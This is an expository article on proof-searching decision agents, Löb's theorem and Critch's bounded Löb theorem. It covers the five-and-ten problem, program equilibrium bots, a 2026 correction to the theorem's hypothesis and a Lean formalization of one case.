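# Decision agents that search for proofs of limited length

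## Agents that act on proofs, and the limit on proof length

A proof-searching agent is an idealised computer program that chooses between actions by looking for mathematical proofs about what each action leads to. Decision theorists use such agents to study choice in a deterministic world. A deterministic program has only one output, so the other actions it "could" take are mathematically impossible, and it isn't obvious what it means to compare them with the one it takes. The agents have no senses and, in the basic version, no probabilities. They have their own source code, the source code of their surroundings, and a formal system, S, in which they can prove things about that code.

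### The basic agent

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the design that later work builds on. A world program U calls an agent program A and returns a number, the utility. A returns an action and can read the source code of both programs. (A program can contain a full description of its own code by a standard trick called quining, so nothing prevents A from reasoning about A.) The agent then does the following:

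1. It searches through proofs in S, up to a fixed maximum length, for theorems of the form "if A() = a then U() = u", with a ranging over actions and u over numbers.
2. Among the theorems it has found, it picks the one with the largest u.
3. It returns the a of that theorem.

Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor. In a simpler example, the agent A chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and U returns the value of the chosen bill. The code of U is enough to prove "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", without examining A's code. The agent finds both theorems and takes the ten-dollar bill.

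One of those two theorems has a false premise, since A does not return 5. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. When the agent acts on a theorem, it makes that theorem's premise true, so the conclusion must be true as well.

A commenter under the post explained why the false premise can't produce conflicting theorems. Suppose S also proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Together with the natural theorem about the ten, this would make "A() = 10" lead to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so S would also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000". The agent would take the ten because of that theorem, U would return 10, and S would have proved something false. The same argument applies to a conflicting result about the five. So if S is consistent, the two natural theorems are the only ones of their kind. The argument assumes that the limit on proof length leaves room for the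 natural theorems and the extra steps, and that the agent considers absurdly high payoffs. Both assumptions can fail.

### What S can prove about proofs

S is usually Peano Arithmetic or an extension of it. Peano Arithmetic is a system of axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in S is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it.

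Arithmetic is about numbers, so Kurt Gödel devised a code that assigns a number to each formula and each proof, which lets arithmetic describe them. "The number p codes a proof of the formula with number x" is then a relation between numbers, like divisibility, though it takes much more work to write out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this relation to define provability: a formula φ is provable if some number p codes a proof of it. The arithmetical sentence that expresses this is written □φ. Peano Arithmetic can also represent every computable function, so "A() = 10", a statement about a program, also counts as a sentence of arithmetic.

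A mathematician speaking outside S writes ⊢ φ to claim that φ has a proof in S. The formula □φ is a sentence of S itself, which S may or may not prove.

S is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Arguments about proof-searching agents often rely on soundness. For example, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers programs that read each other's source code and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Soundness guarantees that anything CUPOD proves about its opponent is true, so CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates.

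Soundness does not guarantee that every true sentence has a proof in S. Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to the claim that it has no proof in S, and if S is sound, that sentence is true and has no proof of any length in S.

### Löb's theorem

Since S is sound, the sentence □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true for every φ. One would expect S to prove all these sentences. It proves hardly any of the interesting ones. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows when a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, and three years later Martin Löb answered with a more general result:

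**Löb's theorem.** If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

So S proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) shows why this is odd, using a conjecture whose truth nobody knows. If S proved the seemingly harmless statement "if this conjecture has a proof, then it is true", S would also prove the conjecture, and would therefore prove a falsehood if the conjecture were false.

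The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, needs three facts about □:

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. (If S proves something, S proves that it is provable.)
- ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (S can chain proofs together.)
- ⊢ □φ → □□φ. (The first fact, now as a theorem of S.)

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies self-referential sentences. Given φ, the lemma yields a sentence ψ with

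⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

In words, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Now assume ⊢ □φ → φ and proceed:

1. Apply the first two facts to the left-to-right half of the equivalence. This gives ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. The third fact gives ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, so the middle term drops out: ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. By the assumption, ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. That is exactly the right-hand side of the equivalence, so ⊢ ψ.
5. By the first fact, ⊢ □ψ. With step 3, ⊢ φ.

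The argument uses the assumption only at step 3. The other steps keep track of which proofs exist, which adds no difficulty in the ordinary theorem because the length of the proofs doesn't matter.

Putting a contradiction in place of φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If a contradiction is provable, then a contradiction" amounts to "S is consistent", so if S proves its own consistency, S proves a contradiction. This also settles a worry that another reader raised about Slepnev's agent. A short argument shows that the agent takes the ten, so the reader worried that the agent could find that argument, prove that it won't take the five, and then derive any payoff for the five. The agent can't do this because the argument assumes that S is consistent, which S can't prove.

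### The five-and-ten problem

The choice between the two bills is trivial, and yet a small change in the agent's search rule is enough to make it go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Decision Theory*, use it as their main illustration of how hard it is for an agent to reason about its own actions. Their programs run roughly like this:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

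A():  look for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if some proof has x > y, return 5
      if none does, return 10
```

Given a long enough search, this agent takes the five. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof with x > y and returns 5. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because its premise, A() = 10, is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be formalized in S, so ⊢ □P → P, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and returns 5.

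The second half of P is valid, though it may look like cheating. In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so a false p makes it true for any q. Once S has proved that p is false, it can therefore prove "if p then q" for every q. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is a theorem about an agent that doesn't take the ten, but it doesn't describe what would happen if the agent took it. A valid proof of such a conditional is called a spurious proof.

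Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because, if assuming that it takes the ten led to a contradiction, that contradiction would also yield a proof that taking the ten has a huge payoff. The Demski–Garrabrant agent lacks this safeguard because it considers only three payoffs and acts on any proof that favours the five. The theorem also has no counterpart that would lead the agent to take the ten, since the code never takes the ten in response to a proof.

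Requiring the agent to rely only on true conditionals wouldn't help. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that uses a module to assign probabilities to conditionals. The module assigns 99% to both "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and receives 5. Both conditionals turn out true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1.

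People don't seem to have this problem. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Demski suggested that a person who knows she will take the ten may well have absurd beliefs about taking the five, such as that she would have to be blind to do it, but these beliefs don't harm her because she takes the ten anyway. A formal agent can instead have absurd beliefs about taking the ten, and so take the five.

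Another participant, Gurkenglas, proposed a fix in which the agent always keeps an infinitesimal chance ε of taking the other action. An agent that acted on P would then expect 5 − 5ε and get 5 + 5ε, so acting on P would no longer make P true. Garrabrant replied with an example of two identical agents, each facing the two bills, who both get nothing if their choices differ. Each agent can then use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the five, which makes the ten look worthless again, at least for an agent that falls back on the five when its proofs conflict. Gurkenglas wasn't persuaded, because the twin also has a chance ε of taking the other action, so nobody can prove that the choices match. The fix may work for the five-and-ten problem alone, but it means the agent never fully commits to an action, and Garrabrant's example makes it doubtful that the fix still works when the environment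 contains copies of the agent.

### Putting a limit on the search

If φ has no proof, a program that searches all possible texts for one never stops, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence is provable. An agent with the instruction "if no proof exists, return 10" is therefore not a program. Critch's *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* notes that such agents "are not even Turing machines".

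A limit on proof length ensures that the search always halts. Critch and colleagues write such a search in a few lines of Python. It generates every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order, passes each one to a proof checker, returns True at the first valid proof, and returns False if the strings run out. This is too slow to be practical for any interesting k. If the search finds no proof, the agent still has to act, so the designer must also give it a default action.

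The length of a proof here means the number of symbols in it. Critch explains why counting lines would be useless: a three-line proof is not short if its first line is too long to fit on any physical computer. Two pieces of notation carry the limit:

- ⊢ₖ φ is the claim, made from outside S, that φ has a proof in S of length at most k.
- □ₖ φ is the sentence inside S that expresses the same thing: some number codes a proof of φ with at most k symbols.

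Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that ⊢ₖ φ holds exactly when □ₖ φ is true of the natural numbers.

The proof-length limit k can change what an agent does. Critch and colleagues match CUPOD against DefectBot, a program that always defects. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates and loses out, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With k = 10⁹, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CUPOD defects.

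The ten-character case also separates four claims that are easy to run together. Let φ be "DefectBot defects against CUPOD(10)".

| Claim | Notation | Does it hold for this φ, with k = 10? |
|---|---|---|
| φ has no short proof | ⊬ₖ φ | Yes |
| The negation of φ has a short proof | ⊢ₖ ¬φ | No |
| S proves that φ has no short proof | ⊢ ¬□ₖ φ | Yes, by a check of every ten-character string |
| φ is false | ¬φ is true | No |

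Because S is sound, a short proof of ¬φ implies that φ is false, and if φ is false, it has no proof of any length. But the lack of a short proof of φ does not establish whether φ is false. If φ has no short proof, S can prove that it has none, since only finitely many strings need checking. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this second proof may not fit within k symbols. An agent can therefore fail to find a proof while another agent with the same limit is unable to prove that it failed.

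### Does the limit make the strangeness go away?

The five-and-ten argument used an agent that searches long enough to find any proof that Löb's theorem guarantees exists. Critch raised the natural suspicion that this idealisation causes the trouble in a series of blog posts about a program called IndignationBot. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1*, Critch defines it as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates if it doesn't.

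*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* shows that the version with unlimited search defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although there seems to be no proof for it to find. Let p be "IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot". If p is provable, then so is "if IndignationBot cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because its premise is provably false. IndignationBot finds this proof and defects, which makes p true. This gives ⊢ □p → p. By Löb's theorem, p is provable, so IndignationBot defects. The argument uses no fact about CooperateBot, so this version of IndignationBot defects against every opponent.

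In Part 3, Critch asks whether the effects of Löb's theorem depend on infinity. An infinite set can be the same size as a proper part of itself, and an infinitely detailed picture can contain a smaller copy of itself, but neither is possible for a finite set or picture. Similarly, perhaps only a reasoner with unlimited resources can model itself completely enough for Löb's theorem to apply. Critch recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several acquaintances expected the effects to persist under a limit on proof length, though Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof.

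There is also a technical reason to take the guess seriously. Suppose an agent searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and acts to make p true if it finds a proof of p. S can prove □ₖ p → p, which means that if p has a proof within that limit, then p is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because it requires the stronger statement □p → p, which covers proofs of any length.

□ₖ φ → φ is almost worthless as a premise, because S proves it for any particular φ and k. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, S proves φ and hence the conditional. If it has none, S can confirm this by checking every string of at most k symbols, and the conditional holds because its antecedent is false. The same argument applies when φ is "0 = 1". No theorem could lead from one such conditional to φ, because S would then prove everything.

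That rules out the most direct way of extending Löb's theorem to limited proofs. It doesn't show that bounded agents behave sensibly, because the conclusion might still follow from a stronger premise. Critch tried a premise about a family of sentences p(k), one for each limit, with a single proof in S that covers all of them.

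## Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Critch's family p(k) is a formula with a blank for a number, such as "the agent that searches proofs of up to k symbols takes the five". The bounded Löb theorem applies to such families. Its proof has the same outline as the proof of the ordinary Löb's theorem, except that every step takes some number of symbols and the steps have to fit within length limits.

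### Where the ordinary proof breaks down

Suppose that S proves □ₖ φ → φ for one sentence φ and one number k. If we repeat Löb's proof with the limit k on every box, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ₖ ψ → φ. The ordinary proof combines a proof of ψ with a proof of □ψ to get a proof of φ, but with the limit this fails in two places.

□ₖ ψ doesn't guarantee □ₖ □ₖ ψ. The straightforward way for S to prove that ψ has a proof is to write out the code of that proof and verify that every line follows the rules. The code of a text with k symbols takes up roughly k symbols, and the verification adds more. So a proof that uses the fact "ψ has a proof of length k" may be longer than k.

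The other is the proof of φ, which contains both the proof of ψ and the proof of □ₖ ψ. This proof can easily exceed 2k symbols, and the assumption □ₖ φ → φ doesn't apply to proofs that long.

Using different limits at different steps fixes both faults. For example, the assumption can cover proofs of φ with up to a million symbols, while ψ refers only to proofs of ψ with up to 4,000. The proof of φ can then be many times longer than the proof of ψ and still stay within the million-symbol limit, so the argument works up to and including ⊢ ψ.

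But Löb's proof has one more step, which uses the fact that ψ is provable. For this step to work, the proof of ψ that S has just obtained must have at most 4,000 symbols. That proof contains the proof of the assumption, which may be too long. When φ is "0 = 1", the assumption can't have a proof short enough to fit, because S would then prove that 0 = 1.

The parameter k removes this last obstacle. Suppose a single proof in S, of fixed length, establishes the assumption for every k. Proving it for a particular k then only requires writing k into the general statement, and k has about lg k binary digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. A million takes 20 digits and 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333. The length limits can therefore grow with k while the proofs that have to fit within them hardly grow.

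Logicians had used this contrast before. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes how Krajíček attached lengths to the three facts about □ that Löb's proof relies on, to study a sentence equivalent to "I have no proof of length at most m". Suppose S proved that, for all m, no proof of a contradiction has length at most m. Substituting a particular m would then prove that instance in about lg m symbols. The instances are known to need longer proofs, which gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

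### The theorem

The cost of verifying a proof inside S enters the theorem through the proof expansion function, E. If a sentence φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then □ₙ φ has a proof of at most E(n) symbols, and S can prove this general fact too. With ∀k for "for every k", and □_f(k) for a box whose limit is f(k), Critch's theorem reads:

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function such that f(k) grows faster than E(C · lg k) for every constant C. If

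⊢ ∀k: □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that

⊢ ∀k > k̂: p(k).

The conclusion gives one proof for all k above k̂ and sets no limit on its length. Substituting a particular k into this proof in S adds only about lg k symbols, so each p(k) has a proof whose length grows only like lg k. For large k this is far below f(k), so the result is still useful for an agent with a limited search. Duclaux and colleagues build this into their version of the theorem, which treats the case f(k) = k and concludes that ⊢ₖ p(k) holds for every k above a threshold. Their version also has a weaker premise, which only has to hold for sufficiently large k.

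The case f(k) = k matters most for agents, because a program such as FairBotₖ searches exactly the proofs of up to k symbols for one that shows its opponent cooperates. The abstract of the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), also mentions theorem provers and formal verification software as systems to which the theorem applies.

The sentence "0 = 1" ruled out a bounded theorem for single sentences. To check the present theorem against it, let p(k) be "0 = 1" for every k. The premise is then that, for every k, no proof of a contradiction has length at most f(k). Since f(k) grows without bound, every possible proof has length at most f(k) for some k, so the premise amounts to the consistency of S. If S is consistent, it can't prove this, and proving finitely many single instances is not enough to establish it.

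Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem may be true but doubted that it was useful. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic also hold in structures that contain, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of these. If k̂ were nonstandard, no real agent could have a limit above it, and two copies of FairBotₖ would never find the proof they need. The objection treats "there is a number k̂" as a statement within S, but in Critch's theorem it is a statement about S, made in ordinary mathematics. The k̂ in the proof is an ordinary number, and S proves a sentence that contains it written out in digits. Since S is sound, that sentence is true of the ordinary numbers.

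### What each step costs

The proof uses four rules for building new proofs from old ones. Three are the facts about □ from the ordinary proof, with proof lengths attached, and the fourth is for sentences that begin with "for every k".

| Rule | What it gives | Length of the new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Implication distribution | From a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, a proof of χ | The two lengths together, plus one more line |
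| Quantifier distribution | From a proof of "for every k, φ(k)", a proof of φ(k) for a particular k | The old length, plus one more line that contains k in digits |
| Bounded necessitation | From a proof of φ with at most n symbols, a proof of □ₙ φ | At most E(n) |
| Bounded inner necessitation | The same rule as a theorem of S: □ₙ φ → □ₘ □ₙ φ, where m = E(n) | Not needed; the limit m = E(n) is part of the theorem |

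S also proves that the first two rules work, so they apply inside a box. For example, S proves that if φ → χ has a proof of at most m symbols and φ has one of at most n, then χ has a proof of at most m + n symbols plus the length of the extra line.

Bounded necessitation takes an existing proof and yields another. Bounded inner necessitation also covers proofs that may not exist, because S proves only a conditional, that if φ has a short proof, then □ₙ φ has a fairly short one. Löb's argument needs this because, halfway through, the provability of ψ is only an assumption made in S.

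Quantifier distribution depends on how S writes numbers. If S wrote k as a row of k strokes, the line that contains k would have more than k symbols, and the theorem would fail for f(k) = k. In binary, each occurrence of k in the line takes only lg k symbols. Critch also assumes that a proof may abbreviate a long expression, so the digits of k need to appear only once. Duclaux and colleagues found that abbreviations are unnecessary. Since k occurs a fixed number of times in a given formula, writing it out in full each time multiplies lg k by a constant, and the theorem allows any constant.

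### A self-referential formula with a parameter

The bounded proof needs a version of Löb's self-referential sentence ψ for each k. Using the ordinary diagonal lemma again for every k would produce infinitely many sentences with nothing to tie them together, each with its own proof, and S couldn't reason about all of them in one argument. The parametric diagonal lemma supplies a single formula instead:

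**Parametric diagonal lemma.** For any formula G(x, k) with two free variables there is a formula ψ(k) such that

⊢ ∀k: ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, k),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of the formula ψ.

The construction is the usual one with k as an extra variable. Let β(x, k) be the formula "G(y, k) holds, where y is the code of the formula obtained by writing the number x into the first blank of formula number x". Let b be the code of β, and let ψ(k) be β(b, k). Then ψ is the result of writing b into the first blank of formula number b, so y is the code of ψ, and ψ(k) is equivalent to G(⌜ψ⌝, k). The argument does not depend on the value of k, so one proof covers every k.

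For the bounded Löb theorem, let G(x, k) be the formula "if writing k into formula number x gives a sentence with a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g is a limit that the proof still has to choose. It must be computable, since otherwise S might have no way to express G. The lemma then gives

⊢ ∀k: ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)).

From here on, □_g stands for a box with the limit g(k), and likewise for f and h.

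### The proof

Three limits are in play. Proofs of p(k) may have up to f(k) symbols, which is the limit in the premise. Proofs of ψ(k) may have up to g(k) symbols. Proofs of the sentence □_g ψ(k), which expresses that ψ(k) has such a proof, may have up to h(k) symbols. The functions g and h have to lie between lg k and f(k), far enough apart that three inequalities hold for large k:

- d · lg k ≤ g(k), so that the actual proof of ψ(k) fits within its limit.
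- E(g(k)) ≤ h(k), so that S can verify a proof of ψ(k) within h(k) symbols.
- g(k) + h(k) + c · lg k ≤ f(k), so that the resulting proof of p(k) falls under the premise.

The constants c and d depend on the lengths of particular proofs in S. The theorem's condition on f ensures that suitable functions g and h exist.

1. The left-to-right half of the equivalence is the sentence ∀k: ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)). It has a proof of some fixed length. By bounded necessitation, S proves that this proof exists. By quantifier distribution, S proves that for every k, the sentence ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) has a proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of lg k.
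2. Inside S, combine this with a supposed proof of ψ(k) of at most g(k) symbols, and then with a supposed proof of □_g ψ(k) of at most h(k) symbols. Two uses of implication distribution give ⊢ ∀k: □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □ₛ p(k)), where s is the sum g(k) + h(k) + c · lg k.
3. By bounded inner necessitation, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then □_g ψ(k) has one of at most E(g(k)) symbols. **Growth rates, inside S:** S uses E(g(k)) ≤ h(k), which holds for all k above some k₁. The middle term of step 2 drops out, which leaves ⊢ ∀k > k₁: □_g ψ(k) → □ₛ p(k).
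4. **Growth rates, inside S:** S uses g(k) + h(k) + c · lg k ≤ f(k), which also holds above k₁ if k₁ is large enough. A proof within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so ⊢ ∀k > k₁: □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k).
5. The premise of the theorem turns □_f p(k) into p(k). This gives ⊢ ∀k > k₁: □_g ψ(k) → p(k).
6. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence for ψ(k), so ⊢ ∀k > k₁: ψ(k).
7. Steps 1 to 6 amount to one proof in S, with a fixed length. By bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution, S proves that for every k > k₁, ψ(k) has a proof of at most d · lg k symbols. **Growth rates, inside S:** S uses d · lg k ≤ g(k), which holds above some k₂. So ⊢ ∀k > k₂: □_g ψ(k), with k₂ chosen to be at least k₁.
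8. Steps 5 and 7 together give ⊢ ∀k > k̂: p(k), where k̂ = k₂.

Step 7 fails for a single sentence, and it explains why the theorem needs such a strong condition on f. The constant d depends on the length of the proof in steps 1 to 6, which is about ψ, and ψ contains a definition of g. So g must be chosen before d is known, and the only safe choice is a g that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of lg k. The function f must be large enough to allow for such a g and for the expansion of proofs of that length, which is why the condition involves E(C · lg k) for every C.

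The inequalities at steps 3, 4 and 7 must be provable in S, not merely true for all large k, because the proof inside S uses them to pass from one length limit to the next. Proving them is routine for simple functions such as f(k) = k. The printed theorem, however, makes an assumption only about how fast f actually grows. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that a gap in the published proof was found in 2026 and that Critch then corrected the hypothesis.

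### A worked example

Let f(k) = k, as for FairBotₖ, and suppose that proofs don't expand, so E(n) = n. Ignoring constants, a simple way to space out the limits is to use geometric means, with g(k) = √(k · lg k) and h(k) = √(k · g(k)). Each function in the sequence lg k, g(k), h(k), f(k) then outgrows the one before it.

For k = 1,000,000, lg k is about 20. The limit g(k) is the square root of 20 million, about 4,470, and h(k) is the square root of 4.47 billion, about 66,900. The proof of ψ(k) takes about 20 symbols, within the limit g(k) of 4,470. Verifying a proof of 4,470 symbols takes another 4,470, within the limit h(k) of 66,900. The resulting proof of p(k) has at most 20 + 4,470 + 66,900 = 71,390 symbols, and the premise covers proofs of up to a million symbols.

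| k | lg k | g(k) | h(k) | Sum of the three | Sum as a share of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 316 | 426 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4,470 | 66,900 | 71,390 | 7% |
| 10¹² | 40 | 6.3 million | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.25% |

The spare room within g(k) and h(k) grows with k, so any fixed constants fit once k is large enough. At k = 1,000,000, the proof of ψ(k) could be more than 200 times longer than lg k and still fit within g(k), and the verification could be almost 15 times longer than the proof it verifies and still fit within h(k).

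The example doesn't show that k̂ is below a million for a real system, where the proof of ψ(k) could well take more than 4,470 symbols. That proof includes the construction of ψ, the premise and the arithmetic of the growth rates, all written out formally.

### How much do proofs expand?

The assumption E(n) = n is unrealistic, because verifying a proof must take more symbols than the proof itself. Critch estimates that E is linear, meaning that S needs at most a fixed number of symbols for each symbol of the proof it verifies. Under this assumption, f(k) only has to grow faster than lg k. The function f(k) = k grows much faster than that, and (lg k)² would also suffice.

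Whether the estimate is right depends partly on how proofs are coded as numbers. Gödel's original coding uses the code of each formula as an exponent, so the code of a proof can have exponentially more digits than the proof has symbols. More economical codings exist, and Critch's 2019 article cites two, one by Tarau and one by Tsai, Chang and Chen. But a short code isn't enough for a linear bound, because the proof must also be verified within S. If verifying a proof with n symbols takes n steps, and the whole code is written out at every step, the total is already about n² symbols. A linear bound requires avoiding nearly all of that repetition.

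Critch left S partly unspecified and listed the properties it should have, including linear expansion. Duclaux and colleagues used a specific system, Peano Arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose proof checker verifies each step. Without assuming anything about expansion, they prove that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16 for their system. This proof takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines devoted to the formal system and the programs that use it. The language, the system, the diagonal lemma and a version of the bounded Löb theorem that assumes the expansion bound take up about 23,000 lines in total.

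Any polynomial bound on E, even n¹⁶, is enough for the theorem with f(k) = k. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of lg k, and a polynomial of a power of lg k is again a power of lg k. Every such power eventually falls far below k. The theorem would be at risk only if the expansion were exponential. If E(n) = 2ⁿ, then E(C · lg k) is k to the power C, and f(k) = k doesn't outgrow that even for C = 1.

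The weaker bound does change the choice of limits. The geometric mean from the example, the square root of k · lg k, no longer works, because its sixteenth power is more than k⁸, which leaves no room for h(k). The limit g(k) has to stay close to lg k. For instance, g(k) = (lg k)² works and still outgrows every multiple of lg k. Its expansion is (lg k)³², which k permanently exceeds only beyond k = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. With linear expansion, the same g would leave ample room at k = 1,000,000.

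This comparison shows how much the guarantee depends on E, but it may reveal little about how long the proofs really are. The degree of 16 is an upper bound obtained from one method of verifying proofs, and a better method could lower it. The polynomial bound is a theorem about one system. Critch's linear estimate is still an assumption, though it may turn out to be correct for some well-designed system.

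Levine poses a related open problem about the ordinary Löb theorem, which puts no limit on the box. If S has a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols, how long might the shortest proof of φ have to be, in terms of k and the length of φ? Löb's own proof suggests that most of the added length comes from the last step, which needs a proof of □ψ. S gets that proof by verifying the proof of ψ, which contains the k-symbol proof of □φ → φ. The overhead therefore depends mainly on how much a proof of about k symbols expands when S verifies it. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for at least one standard system. A designer could use such a bound to calculate how many symbols are enough for the argument, whereas the existing theorem only guarantees that some number is enough.

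## The 2026 correction to the theorem and the unknown threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded Löb theorem. Levine was collecting open problems for mathematicians interested in AI safety, and had asked Sol to check whether problems written by Anthropic's model Claude Fable were really open, well posed and relevant. Sol found the gap while checking a problem about the length of proofs in Löb's theorem, and proposed a repair, which Levine lists as MAIS-P2. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on July 28.

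### A comparison that S can't prove

Levine's survey doesn't identify the gap. The best clue is an open problem, which is to obtain "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". One function dominates another if it is larger from some point on, and "internal" presumably means that S has to prove this. That would fit the proof in the 2016 preprint, where S has to use growth comparisons. Critch's hypothesis ensures that these comparisons are true, but not that S can prove them. This missing guarantee is probably the gap, though Levine's wording doesn't settle it.

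Whatever Sol found, the hypothesis is too weak as printed. It allows any computable f, and S can only refer to f through some program that computes it. Let f(k) be the output of this program:

1. Check every text of at most k symbols.
2. If none of them is a proof of a contradiction in S, return k.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

S is consistent, so the program always returns k, which grows fast enough for the theorem. Let p(k) be "0 = 1" for every k. The premise is then again that no proof of a contradiction has length at most f(k). S can't prove this if it can prove that the limit grows without bound, but it can prove it for this f by considering two cases. If no proof of a contradiction has at most k symbols, then f(k) = k and the premise holds. If there is such a proof, then f(k) = 0, and the premise holds because no proof has length 0. So S can prove the premise, and the theorem would imply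 that S proves 0 = 1.

The argument for the theorem fails at the step where S has to prove that g(k) + h(k) + c · lg k ≤ f(k) for all large k. For this f, S would have to prove that f(k) is not 0 for large k, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

The problem is in the program, since the function itself is just f(k) = k. S can prove everything the theorem needs about a program that returns its input, but it can't prove that the two programs always give the same output. A correct hypothesis therefore has to require that S can prove the growth comparisons for the definition of f that it uses. FairBotₖ still meets this requirement, because the comparisons are easy to prove for its limit, k.

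### The proof in Lean

By September 2026, a version of the theorem had a machine-checked proof in Lean, in what Levine calls a "bespoke proof calculus". Levine cites *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which Duclaux, Formenti and others presented at a machine learning workshop that summer. The November 2026 paper by Duclaux and colleagues instead uses Peano Arithmetic with one extra axiom, that the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" stand for 0 and 1, in one order or the other.

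The change of system matters because someone who designs a special calculus can choose rules that keep reasoning about proofs short. In Peano Arithmetic the rules are already fixed, so we have to work out how long that reasoning is. Duclaux and colleagues also count length strictly. Their proofs are trees with a set of formulas at each node. The length of a proof includes every symbol at every node, so a formula that appears at ten nodes counts ten times.

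Language models wrote most of the Lean code. This doesn't make the result less reliable, because a reader only has to trust Lean's checker, an existing library of formal logic and ten definitions. Lean would also reject a step that used an inequality inside S without a proof of it in S, so this version can't contain the suspected gap. But Duclaux and colleagues prove only the case f(k) = k. For other functions, the theorem still depends on Critch's corrected hypothesis.

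### Could k̂ be a nonstandard number?

Ten years earlier, Stevens had objected that k̂ might be nonstandard. This objection assumes that the agent works inside some structure that satisfies the axioms of Peano Arithmetic and has no way to tell which one.

Even the proofs might be nonstandard. Suppose a₀ is an axiom and S proves that each aᵢ implies aᵢ₊₁. For an ordinary number k, the chain from a₀ to aₖ is an ordinary proof. For a nonstandard K, the structure contains an object that meets the arithmetical definition of a proof of a_K, but nobody could finish writing it out. Stevens concluded that two copies of FairBotₖ might need a proof like this to cooperate, and no computer could find it.

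The objection fails for k̂ because Critch's theorem fixes it outside S. It fails for the proofs because the agent doesn't work inside a structure. The agent is a program that checks texts of at most k symbols, and for an ordinary k there are only finitely many of these. Duclaux and colleagues build this into their definition of □ₖ, which considers only code numbers below a bound that depends on k. Every structure that satisfies the axioms has the same numbers below an ordinary bound, so nonstandard proofs can't get in. (Stevens counts lines instead of symbols, and by that measure even a three-line proof could contain a nonstandard formula.)

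Nonstandard numbers do complicate the growth comparisons, however. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if S can't prove a sentence, the sentence is false in some structure that satisfies the axioms of S. S can't prove its own consistency, so one of these structures contains a "proof" of a contradiction whose length K is nonstandard. In that structure, the program from the counterexample returns 0 for every k from K onward, although it returns k for every ordinary k. Everything S proves is true in that structure, so S can't prove that f keeps growing.

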